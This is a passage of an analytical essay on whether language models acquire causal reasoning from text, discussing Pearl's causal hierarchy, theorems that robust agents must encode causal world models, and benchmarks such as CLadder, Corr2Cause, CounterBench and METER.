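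They also asked the models about every pair of variables in six causal graphs, using five wordings and no data. Small changes of wording changed GPT-3's graphs considerably. GPT-3 came closest to the correct graphs on most of the six, but it also drew few arrows, which reduces errors when the correct graph has few. In one graph, burglaries and earthquakes set off an alarm, which leads John and Mary to phone. That graph has four arrows, so a graph with none would have four errors, and GPT-3 averaged 4.6. GPT-4 replied that it knew nothing about John or Mary and could not say what they would do. These replies are reasonable, but the researchers did not score them. The example comes from a textbook, so one would expect a model that only repeats text to give the textbook's answer.

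For the last experiment, the researchers built a system that does answer by looking facts up. They took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge, and wrote each pair as sentences in both directions. To decide whether to draw an arrow, the system found the stored sentence most similar to the question, according to one of OpenAI's text-comparison models. On some graphs, this worked better than asking GPT-3 directly, including one for which the database contained "smoking causes cancer". But it tended to get the direction of cause and effect wrong. When the question was whether driving style causes the level of remaining fuel, one wording matched the reversed sentence, in which lack of fuel causes driving. The experiment shows that lookup can produce some correct answers, but it doesn't show that language models produce theirs this way.

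Zečević and colleagues count correct answers as recitation and wrong answers as a sign that the models are "weak" parrots, so no score could have counted against their conjecture. They accept that they cannot give a definitive answer, which makes the abstract's statement that language models "cannot be causal" much too strong.

### Learning mechanisms by reading

Before ChatGPT existed, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked newcomers to the field for the strongest counterargument to Pearl's claim that networks cannot learn to reason about interventions and counterfactuals from supervised or self-supervised data. He included the problem in *Alignment research exercises* and gave it two stars out of three for difficulty. One reader had thought about it and found no convincing counterargument.

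Another reader suggested that the hard part of causal modelling is telling plausible causes from ridiculous ones. If lightning strikes someone in a vaccine trial, we know from common sense not to blame the vaccine, and GPT-3 had picked up a little common sense from text. This is a good partial answer, since people's writing is full of the assumptions needed to infer causes from observational data.

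A network that only reads can learn from more than observational data, because some of the text describes experiments that other people carried out. Its learning is still passive, since it does not choose its data. Alex Molak, host of the Causal Bandits Podcast, credits this point to Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind. Pearl's own account of text is consistent with it.

People also acquire most of their causal knowledge from text. Zečević and colleagues suggest that understanding requires learning from measurements instead. By that standard, most doctors do not understand most of medicine. Pearl compared language models to pupils whose teachers never did an experiment and learned from other teachers, who learned from books. He thinks people differ because they are born with a causal template, which they update as they learn. If so, the important question is whether a network acquires something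 like that template, and we cannot answer it just by knowing that the network learned from text.

There is also reason to expect that predicting text pushes a network beyond repetition. Imagine a row of 20 lamps in which each lamp copies the one on its left, and a large body of text about what happens when people switch lamps by hand. There are 380 questions of the form "Does switching lamp 5 affect lamp 9?" and 6,840 of the form "If I switch lamp 2 on and hold lamp 5 off, is lamp 9 on?" A network could store every answer separately, or it could store the order of the lamps and one rule. If the text covers enough of these questions and the network has limited room, the rule will give better predictions and will also answer questions that the text doesn't cover.

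This argument shows that the rule is compact, but only experiments can show whether training will find it. The rule also saves a lot over memorisation only where a few mechanisms lie behind many different statements, as in electronics, programming and mechanics. "Smoking causes cancer" appears in nearly the same form in many texts, so memorising it takes very little capacity. This is one reason a single model might learn structure in some subjects and repeat sayings in others.

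A network trained on text compresses what people wrote, including their mistakes. Pearl's example in the 2024 interview was malaria, which people once blamed on bad air from swamps. That theory implies wearing a mask, rather than using a net to keep out the mosquitoes that transmit the disease. A network trained only on texts from before the mosquitoes' role was discovered would predict them best by learning the bad-air theory. Its causal model might be coherent, but it would be wrong about malaria, and the network would recommend a mask.

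### The mini-Lovelace objection

Pearl and Mackenzie proposed a "mini-Turing test", in which a machine hears a simple story and has to answer questions about causes as well as a three-year-old. Tiehen expects language models to pass it eventually, and thinks this is a fault in the test. He argues that a model could pass without grasping interventions or counterfactuals, because the model depends entirely on people who acted, imagined and described what they had done. He calls this a "mini-Lovelace" reply, after Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to originate anything".

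Tiehen is right that the model depends on people. If nobody had ever intervened in anything, a network could learn nothing about interventions from text. But someone who has learned about volcanoes entirely from books depends on other people's observations in the same way, and may still reason well about an eruption that no book describes. Tiehen's argument shows that passing the mini-Turing test is not enough to establish that a model understands causes, but it does not show that the models that pass lack this understanding.

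One could test the objection with the row of lamps by training a network on reports in which people only ever switch one lamp at a time, and then asking about lamp 9 when someone has switched lamp 2 on and is holding lamp 5 off. According to the reports, switching lamp 2 on turns lamp 9 on, and switching lamp 5 off turns lamp 9 off. Repeating them does not show which result applies when both are done. The answer is "off", because lamp 2 can affect lamp 9 only through lamp 5. Pearl told Mackenzie that combining interventions in this way requires a causal model. A network that did it reliably, for many combinations that nobody had described, would be producing causal conclusions that were not in its training text.

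The objection is stronger where people have not done the relevant experiment and their theories are wrong. Pearl proposes a machine scientist that would make small changes to an existing causal model and test them. For malaria, it would look for something that comes between the swamp and the disease, such as mosquitoes. A network that had read only the bad-air literature might still suggest mosquitoes, since the writers would have mentioned them as a feature of swamps. Someone would have to try the nets to find out whether the suggestion was right.

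## Theorems that capable agents must contain causal models

The causal hierarchy theorem limits what a learner can work out from its data. Another group of theorems shows what an agent must have worked out in order to succeed. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to reach a goal, and its policy is the rule that gives an action for each situation.

The good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) shows only that at least one optimal controller of a system acts as a fixed function of the system's state, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. A controller that always does the same thing could qualify. People often cite the theorem for the stronger claim that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt prove a result about causal models that is closer to that claim.

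### Regret and shifts

In the barometer example, low pressure occurs on 20% of days, and 70% of those days have a storm. Suppose an agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it earns 6 points in any weather. Going without earns 10 points on a dry day and 0 in a storm, so the umbrella is better when the chance of a storm is above 40%.

Regret is the expected utility that an agent loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. If someone pushes the needle down, the chance of a storm stays at 14%, so going without an umbrella is worth 8.6 points on average. An agent that treats the pushed needle as a sign of a storm carries the umbrella and gets 6 points, so its regret is 2.6.

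Richens and Everitt treat a change in conditions, or distribution shift, as an intervention on the system. An intervention may set a variable to a particular value or change its value by a fixed rule, such as adding five degrees to every temperature. They also allow mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

Their theorem is that if an agent has zero regret under all these shifts, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its utility. This holds under several assumptions:

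- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- Its action does not change the variables that matter to its utility. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.
- No single policy is best under all conditions.
- The list of variables includes every common cause.

The theorem also allows for exceptions among finely tuned systems, but these have measure zero.

### Reading causes off an agent's choices

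The proof gives a procedure for extracting the causal model. Whoever runs it must know the agent's utility function and the list of variables. To find p, the chance of a storm after someone pushes the needle down, we proceed as follows:

1. We pick a second intervention that calls for the opposite decision. The agent leaves its umbrella at home when someone pushes the needle, so we pick one that forces a storm.
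2. We tell the agent that the first intervention will happen with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The overall chance of a storm is then qp + (1 − q).
3. We vary q and watch for the point at which the agent changes its decision. An agent with no regret switches when the overall chance of a storm is 40%, which means that q = 0.6/(1 − p).
4. The agent switches at about q = 0.698, so p = 0.14.

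Richens and Everitt's worked example gives the two ranges of q the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect the result.

We can repeat the procedure while holding the pressure low. The agent now carries the umbrella, so the second intervention has to prevent a storm. The agent's decision switches at about q = 0.571, which gives a 70% chance of a storm. Holding the pressure high gives 0%. Moving the needle while the pressure stays fixed changes neither probability, so the graph has an arrow from pressure to storm and none from needle to storm. Dividing 0.14 by 0.70 also gives the 20% chance of low pressure, although we never tested for it directly. For larger systems, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect utility and works back through their causes.

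An imperfect agent reveals p only within a range. If its regret can be as high as 0.5 points, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.76, which places p between 6% and 21%. With regret of at most 0.05, the range is 13% to 15%. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, when regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the procedure may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret.

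The theorem implies that robustness is as hard to learn as causation. If the training data don't determine the direction of cause and effect, no training method can guarantee robustness without further data or assumptions. The theorem doesn't show that causes can be extracted from correlations, because it starts from an agent's decisions under interventions, which are already second-level information.

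The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, whereas the theorem's agent is told about them. Richens and Everitt reply that an agent that copes without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem covers it too. The reply is logically correct, but such an agent may not exist. An agent that sees only a low needle should carry an umbrella if the needle fell naturally and leave it at home if someone pushed the needle. It cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot have low regret in both, and the theorem does not apply to it.

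The assumption that actions leave the environment unchanged excludes most of what people call agents. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the theorem without this assumption. Its example is a robot that moves around an industrial plant and transforms products.

### Agents that pursue long goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, and taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see the state fully and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth, n,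 is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

The proof again looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that each push by a robot opens a sticky door 30% of the time. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

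- Turn left first, and then have the door open on at most k of ten pushes.
- Turn right first, and then have the door open on more than k of ten pushes.

When k is 2, turning left succeeds with probability 38% and turning right with 62%, so the robot should turn right. When k is 3, turning left succeeds with probability 65%, so it should turn left. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 30% for the door. A robot with a failure rate of 0.37 would still have to switch there, because the worse option falls too far short of the better one both when k is 2 and when k is 3.

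In general, if p is the true probability that an action leads to a given next state, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (ten pushes) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 (100 pushes) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 (1,000 pushes) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

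Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on deep enough goals must therefore encode accurate probabilities. Its probabilities for rare events can still have large relative errors.

This success rate on every goal is a strict requirement, and the agents that Richens and colleagues trained did not meet it. In random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the probabilities recovered from them. Those probabilities were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved with depth at the predicted rate. This suggests that the result can hold approximately even when its assumptions are not met, at least in small artificial environments.

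Short-sighted agents are exempt from this requirement. If all of an agent's goals concern what happens immediately after its first action, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. A robot choosing between two doors would make the same choice whether they opened 90% and 80% of the time or 50% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about the size of the probabilities.

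Their theorem also recovers less causal information than the 2024 one. Suppose an agent has only one button, which randomly turns two lamps, X and Y, both on or both off. The transition probabilities are the same whether X powers Y or Y powers X, and so are the best ways to reach any goal with the button. But if an electrician disconnects Y, X goes dark only if Y was powering it. An agent can therefore excel at pursuing new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which lamp powers the other, but it needs that knowledge to adapt when the environment changes.

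### Weaker assumptions

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for failure rates below one half. Some such limit is necessary. For example, a robot could toss a coin to decide whether to turn left or right, and then push the door as required. It would achieve the goal half the time whatever the door is like, so its failure rate would be at most one half, but its choices would contain no information about the door.

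*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, March 2026) assumes low average regret over a set of test goals instead of success on every goal. Nayebi treats each test as a bet on whether something will happen. If it has a 75% chance of happening, an agent that falls 5% short of the best possible success rate can put a probability of at most 7.5% on the wrong bet. If the chance is close to 50%, low regret reveals little, because either bet does about equally well.

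He also covers agents that see only part of their environment. Simple bets cannot recover the probabilities in this case, because an agent that bets on a storm when it thinks the chance is 70% would make the same bet at 90%. Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which it starts to prefer the lottery shows how likely it considers the event. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 1%, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.15. This method recovers what the agent will observe after each sequence of actions, but not necessarily the hidden mechanisms, since different mechanisms can produce the same observations. Nayebi's results also reach only the second level of the ladder, because knowing the effects of actions does not generally determine the answers to counterfactual questions.

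An agent that isn't told about the pushed barometer needle might still work it out by remembering that the needle stayed low through a week of clear skies. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between two environments if they require different actions in the same state and good policies are likely to reach that state. For example, if the agent's overall loss is at most a tenth of the loss from the wrong action, adjusted for delay and the chance of reaching the state, the two distributions of memory must be at least 0.8 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

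Yamin and colleagues' second theorem, that the environment's dynamics can be decoded from the agent's memory, is less informative. It assumes that the values of a rich set of test goals can be predicted from the memory. Because those values are defined as averages over the possible next states, this is close to assuming that the memory contains the dynamics.

### What follows for language models

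Nobody has shown that a deployed language model is robust enough for these theorems to apply. A high benchmark score does not establish low regret under every mixture of interventions, or success on every goal up to some depth. Nayebi's version can use average scores, but it implies only that the model makes the distinctions the tests require, and a test of familiar questions about smoking and barometers requires very few distinctions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, also derive limits on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict its behaviour in new environments, even assuming that a world model guides the agent.

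In these theorems, an agent "contains" a causal model only in the sense that someone could recover the model from the agent's choices. A table listing the right umbrella decision for each intervention and each range of q would contain the 14% figure in this sense, even though the figure does not appear in it. The Alignment Forum post argues that the term "world model" is therefore misleading because it suggests a separate part of the system that the agent consults. Richens and colleagues accept that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. A network with limited capacity would probably need something more compact than such a table, but the theorems do not prove this.

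Language models fit one of the 2024 theorem's assumptions unusually well, because a user can tell them in the prompt what has changed. We could describe the pushed needle, vary q and see where the model's advice switches. But if the prompt also gives the barometer's equations, a correct switch shows only that the model can calculate with them. The theorem requires the information to be present somewhere, but it may have come from the prompt instead of the weights.

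The theorems also do not show that training on text will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent will fail to learn this model if the training data do not determine it.

The theorems give the causal-language hypothesis a testable consequence. If a model has learned only how people talk about a system, and the theorems' other assumptions hold, it must give bad advice under at least one intervention on that system. The theorems don't identify that intervention, and it may be one that nobody would ever make.

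## Question-and-answer tests of causal reasoning

The most direct way to test for the errors predicted by the causal-language hypothesis is to ask a model many causal questions and mark the answers. Researchers have done this on a large scale since 2023. The meaning of a score depends on how much information the questions supply. A model must rely on what it already knows if a question gives only the names of two variables, but it only has to work out what follows if the question fully describes an invented system.

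### Familiar variables

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) tested whether OpenAI's models could tell which of two named variables, such as the age and length of an abalone (a sea snail), was the cause. One set of questions used the Tübingen pairs, 108 pairs of variables that researchers had collected to test programs that infer the direction of causation from measurements. GPT-4 got 96% right without seeing any measurements, compared with 83% for the best of those programs.

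The program had to infer the causal direction from columns of numbers, whereas GPT-4 only needed to know that animals grow as they age. GPT-4's score shows that it could retrieve plenty of causal knowledge, which both hypotheses predict.

Kıcıman and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the test. They gave GPT-4 the row number and the two variable names from the published file and asked it to fill in the rest of the row, including the correct direction. It got 61% of the missing cells and 25% of the full rows right, so the file was almost certainly in its training data. They then collected 67 new pairs, such as ambient temperature and battery capacity, from books published after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 got 98.5% of these right. It can't have memorised these answers from the test file, but it may still have recalled the underlying facts from other text, because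 people knew that temperature affects batteries long before 2021.

The wording of the question greatly affected the score. On 475 pairs of medical conditions related to nerve pain, an older model, text-davinci-003, scored 55% when the researchers asked separately whether A changes B and whether B changes A. It scored 86% when they asked it to choose the more likely direction and reason step by step. Anyone who asked only the separate questions would have concluded that the model had learned almost nothing about the subject.

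Some answers marked wrong were also better than the official ones. The medical answer key listed a compressed nerve in the lower back as a cause of obesity. The model answered that obesity causes the compression, which published research supports.

A conversation with GPT-4 about a toy shop is more revealing than the scores. The shop's sales rose in December, after the owner bought a new advertisement, and GPT-4 warned that the holidays might explain the rise. It recommended showing each advertisement to a different group of customers and comparing the sales. The owner then reported showing the old advertisement to newspaper readers and the new one to people online, where sales were higher, and GPT-4 recommended the new advertisement. But the two audiences could differ in size and in how many toys they buy, so this comparison had the same kind of flaw GPT-4 had just warned about. GPT-4 spotted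 the familiar confounder, the holiday rise in toy sales, but missed the less familiar one. This is one conversation with an old model, but it is what we would expect from a model that had learned causal language without causal structure.

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, designed a test in which matching words leads to wrong answers. Each pair of questions uses the same events:

- Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season? (No.)
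- Will monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes.)

One question goes into the fine-tuning data and the other into the test, so a model that answers by recalling the most similar training question will get the test question wrong. Other pairs use the same sentence patterns with events that reverse the answers, such as typing practice, typing speed and "city budget week", so the pattern alone doesn't give the answer either.

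Models trained only on the answers did poorly. Training on intermediate reasoning steps helped, although adding irrelevant text before the steps reduced the benefit. This text did less harm when training had gradually removed the written steps, so that the model had to do more of the reasoning internally. These results show that fine-tuning can teach a model to match words instead of using what it knows. Even a high score would not show that a model had learned causal structure, because it could have answered from text it had read, such as a statement that monsoons increase umbrella sales.

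### Invented systems

To stop models from relying on remembered facts, researchers turned to questions that contain all the information needed to answer them. *CLADDER* (Jin, Chen and colleagues) uses a program to generate such questions. The program picks a causal graph of three or four variables, a question type from one of the ladder's three levels, and a set of probabilities. It then computes the answer with Pearl's rules and turns the problem into a story.

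In their main example, half the population is vulnerable to a disease, and vulnerability affects both who takes a vaccine and who dies. The death rates are:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 4% | 7% |
| Strong | 1% | 5.8% |

One test question is whether vaccination increases the likelihood of death. The answer is no, because the death rate would be 2.5% if everyone took the vaccine (the average of 4% and 1%) and 6.4% if nobody did (the average of 7% and 5.8%).

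As a trap, the question also gives overall death rates of 5% for the vaccinated and 4.5% for the unvaccinated, which make the vaccine look harmful. These figures are impossible, because each group's overall rate must fall between the rates for its vulnerable and non-vulnerable members, which are 4% and 1% for the vaccinated and 7% and 5.8% for the unvaccinated. The mistake doesn't change the answer, because the calculation doesn't use the overall rates. But a reader careful enough to notice the contradiction would wonder which numbers to trust.

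GPT-4 got 62% of the CLadder questions right, compared with about 50% for guessing. It reached 70% when prompted to draw the graph, classify the question, write down the formula and then put in the numbers.

A harder kind of question leaves out the graph and gives only correlations. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) built the Corr2Cause benchmark from such questions. For example, suppose that A, B and C are the only variables. A and C each correlate with B, but A is independent of C. Does A cause B?

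1. A and C are independent, so there is no arrow between them.
2. B correlates with both, so it has an arrow to or from each.
3. If B caused A or C, or both, then A and C would be correlated, through a chain or a fork.
4. The only graph left is A → B ← C, so the answer is yes.

If the question had said only that A correlates with B, the answer would have been no, because B might cause A. "No" is the right answer to 87 of the 90 questions about three variables and to about 81% of the whole dataset, so a model can get high accuracy without reasoning by always answering "no". Nearly all the questions are about six variables, which means there are 5,984 different graphs to consider. The premises of these questions are more than 400 tokens long on average.

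Jin and colleagues tested 17 models on Corr2Cause and found that they scored close to random. Fine-tuning raised the scores, but the fine-tuned models failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. The deduction above works for any three letters, so renaming the variables would not have affected a model that had learned it. This was probably the best evidence at the time that training on causal questions teaches models patterns of words.

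It is weaker evidence about current models, many of which reason at length before answering. Roy and Parbhoo's method of splitting each deduction into short questions raised scores substantially, so a model that fails the long question has probably lost track of the many graphs rather than misunderstood what a correlation implies.

Renaming the variables in CLadder questions no longer makes a difference to a strong model's score. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on versions with invented words for variables and with absurd causes and effects. With reasoning switched on, it scored between 94% and 95% on all of them.

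### Shortcuts in the generated questions

Clarke and colleagues nevertheless argue that such scores are very weak evidence about causal reasoning. They generated 9,866 new questions with the CLadder program and trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. It got 87% right using only surface features of each question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase" or "less likely".

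A reader can nearly always answer a question about the effect of a treatment by comparing two of the probabilities and checking whether the question uses "increase" or "decrease". In the vaccine example, the reader only has to see that 4% is less than 7%. Language models can learn these shortcuts too. Four open models that initially scored between 52% and 64% all passed 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 CLadder questions, and 94% after 16,000. CLadder has been public since 2023 and many people have copied it, so later models may well have trained on it.

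The researchers then removed the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. Even without probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Single words also affected the answers more than they should. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

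From all this, Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from exposure to its data. Their own results by type of question count against this explanation:

| Percentage correct | All questions | Effect of a treatment | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 98.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
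| GPT-5.5, direct answer | 81.4 | 96.2 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 99.6 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct answer | 84.4 | 97.4 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 99.1 | 69.7 | 93.4 |

In collider-bias questions, selecting cases by a common effect makes its two independent causes look related. The correct answer depends only on whether the question says "affect" or "not affect", which makes this the easiest shortcut in the test. The random forest got every question right. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in the study, got only 70% right, although it should have done best here if it had learned the program's patterns.

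The deterministic counterfactuals, questions like Pearl's firing squad in which the equations have no randomness, show the reverse. The random forest did no better than guessing, so its surface features contain no useful shortcut. Yet both of the newest models scored above 93% when they reasoned first, and more than 20 points lower when they answered directly. Exposure to CLadder's data can't easily explain that difference, since switching on reasoning doesn't change what a model trained on. The simplest explanation is that the models worked out the answers, though a subtler shortcut may exist.

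The deletion experiments are also weaker evidence against causal reasoning than they look. A person given the vaccine question without its numbers would still guess, correctly, that vaccines don't increase deaths. Someone given it without the description of the graph could often reconstruct the graph from the death rates by vulnerability and vaccination. Repeating the deletions on the stories with invented words would help to settle this, because common sense can't supply the answers there. In the test that deleted the word "hard", the model appears to have been answering without reasoning. On questions of that type, GPT-5.2 got 75% right when it answered directly and 99% when it reasoned.

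Clarke and colleagues have shown that an overall CLadder score can't establish causal reasoning, though this doesn't mean the models lack the ability. The results may also understate what the best systems can do, because GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the frontier but no longer at it when the study appeared. As the paper advises, future studies should report a simple trained classifier's score alongside the language models' scores.

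### Failures that may lie in the question

Part of the case against the models comes from a different test, on which every commercial model in that study scored between 48% and 53%, about the same as a coin toss. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, wrote its 1,200 yes-or-no questions about chains of invented events. One question, which uses the word "causes" for each link, describes this system:

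- Nuv brings about Splee, Blen and Druk.
- The absence of Druk brings about Plog.
- Plog leads to Skrim.
- Either Skrim or Druk is enough for Zimb.
- Zimb leads to Yurd, which leads to Wrox.

If neither Nuv nor Splee happened, would Wrox still happen? Without Nuv there is no Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, which causes Skrim, then Zimb, Yurd and Wrox, so the answer is yes. A tempting mistake is to assume that removing the first event prevents all the later ones.

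GPT-5.5 can probably do this, because much weaker models can. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 53% with an ordinary prompt, but 89% with worked examples and instructions to extract the facts, apply the change, trace its consequences and check the result. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 52% to 92%. Clarke and colleagues used a "one-word prompt", which presumably asks for a one-word answer, and the models they tested scored at chance even with reasoning switched on.

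The problem may be how the models interpret the question. In ordinary English, "Nuv causes Druk" does not mean that Druk never happens without Nuv, but the answer key relies on that meaning. The questions support this reading by ruling out unmentioned factors, though a model could still conclude that nothing definite follows from the absence of a cause. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference got 97.75% of a sample right, but they had first studied practice examples and agreed on how to mark them, which a model given a short prompt has not done. A list of the models' answers would help identify the problem, since answering "no" to every question also scores 50%.

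This test is hard to interpret for two more reasons. First, the random forest scored 79% on CounterBench, even though its features were useless for the most similar questions in CLadder. Until someone explains that, we can't tell what the 79% measures. Second, a worked example in the instructions describes an impossible situation. The question says that an event called hwax occurred, but hwax requires pexu to occur without kraz, and pexu always causes kraz. Models did much better with these instructions, so they must have picked up the general procedure despite the faulty example.

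Stories in natural prose avoid some of these problems, because the reader knows what the words mean. Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 identified necessary and sufficient causes with 86% accuracy on a set of 15 short stories. It was 70% accurate at judging whether somebody's action was normal, which people take into account when they decide what caused an event.

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test, with 4,145 passages and three multiple-choice questions about each. One passage describes a patient whose blocked artery cut off blood to his heart. The damage grew over the four hours the blockage went untreated.

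| METER's level | Question | Answer | GPT-5, all passages | Gemini 3 Pro, all passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | What cut off the blood supply? | The blockage | 93% | 94% |
| Intervention | What will happen if doctors reopen the artery? | Blood flow will return | 82% | 82% |
| Counterfactual | Would there have been less damage if staff had found the blockage at the first screening? | Yes | 72% | 73% |

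Each METER question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. Showing Gemini 3 Pro some examples beforehand raised its score on counterfactual questions to 77%. By the time METER came out, OpenAI and Google had both released newer models than the ones tested.

The scores fall in the order of Pearl's ladder, but METER's levels differ from his. Its discovery questions only require finding a cause that the passage describes, sometimes next to a word like "because", whereas Pearl's bottom level is about correlation. The drop between levels therefore suggests that models are better at finding a stated cause than at working out what would follow from a change, which fits the causal-language hypothesis fairly well. When models got discovery questions wrong, they tended to choose true but irrelevant facts from the passage. At the higher levels, their answers more often departed from the passage.

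Some of the drop may come from how the researchers made the questions. For discovery questions, they took the correct answer, a cause or effect, from the annotations of an existing dataset. For the other levels, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the hypothetical change and the answer, and people then edited or rejected the output. It is harder to write a single correct answer about what would have happened than about what did happen.

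The researchers also removed every cause-and-effect pair that GPT-5 or either of two other models labeled as linked without seeing the passage. This is a good way to prevent models from answering from memory. But it means GPT-5 is tested only on pairs for which its background knowledge suggested no causal link, so it may do better on ordinary texts.

### Comparison with people

Scores against an answer key cannot show whether a model reasons as people do. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 university students on the same 11 judgments. Each judgment was about a collider, in which two independent causes can each produce the same effect. The stories, about the economy, the weather and society, gave no probabilities, so there was no single right answer and the researchers looked for patterns in the judgments instead.

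An alarm that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off has this structure. If the alarm is ringing and there was no earthquake, we should suspect a burglar. If there was an earthquake, a burglary is less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Psychologists call this explaining away. The students did it only weakly, with a difference of about 10 percentage points between the two cases. The difference was much larger for most of the models.

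The students also let one cause affect their belief in the other when they knew nothing about the effect, as if news of an earthquake changed the chance of a burglary. This is a mistake because the instructions said that the causes were independent, and most models didn't make it.

To measure how strictly each participant followed the stated rules, Dettki and colleagues fitted a small causal model to the judgments. In this model, the effect occurs with probability b when neither cause is present. The two causes have strengths m₁ and m₂, and when both are present the probability of the effect is

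1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

The rule-following score is the average of m₁ and m₂, minus b. It is 1 for someone who thinks each cause always works and nothing else produces the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to 1, and most models scored higher than the students. A few scored lower than the students when they answered directly, but about the same or slightly higher when they reasoned step by step.

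Strict rule-following isn't always better. Suppose that a burglary and an earthquake each have a 50% prior probability. Someone who follows the rules strictly should be certain of a burglary if the alarm rings without an earthquake, and put it at 50% if there was an earthquake. Now suppose that the alarm goes off 40% of the time for no stated reason, and that each cause, when present, independently has a 50% chance of triggering it. The correct estimates are then 64% and 55%, a difference of 9 points, which is close to what the students gave. Their weak explaining away could therefore be sound reasoning by people who know that alarms malfunction. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts did not specify whether to consider unmentioned causes.

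Many models became less consistent when the researchers inserted irrelevant text, either meaningless filler or sentences from one of the other stories, such as a definition of interest rates. Many models then explained away less, and more of them treated the independent causes as related. Reasoning step by step largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed under any of the conditions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed a lot unless it reasoned first. The students never saw the irrelevant text, so we don't know whether it would have distracted them less.

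These results are mild evidence against the simplest form of the causal-language hypothesis. A model that only imitated how people judge causes should have made the same mistakes they do. But the training text also includes textbooks that explain the correct reasoning about burglars and earthquakes, and a model might have imitated those.

### Whether following a method counts as causal reasoning

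Learning a method from a textbook is legitimate. Statistics students learn the calculation that solves the vaccine question this way, and we say they are reasoning about causes when they apply it to a new drug. Learning to answer "no" whenever a question contains a certain phrase is different, because that rule stops working when someone rewords the questions. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the program that generates the questions private, so that no model can train on patterns in how it writes them. A high score on such a test would be much better evidence that a model had learned the method.

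Nobody has written about what Nuv does to Wrox, so a model that reliably gets such questions right is doing more than repeating causal facts, contrary to what Zečević and colleagues conjectured. It seems reasonable to call this causal reasoning, whether or not the model's written steps produce the answer. One could object that a model following a method in words does no more than the program that computed CLadder's answer key, which has no understanding of vaccines, but the same objection would apply to a statistician working with pen and paper.

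These tests cover only part of what a person needs to reason about causes. CLadder and CounterBench state every arrow in the graph, so a correct answer shows that a model can use a causal structure, but not that it has one stored in its weights. The Tübingen pairs do test stored knowledge, but only of arrows that people have already described. The toy-shop owner needed someone to notice a possibility nobody had mentioned, that newspaper readers and online customers might differ, rather than to apply a formula or recall a well-known fact. None of these tests measures how often a model notices such possibilities in an unfamiliar situation.

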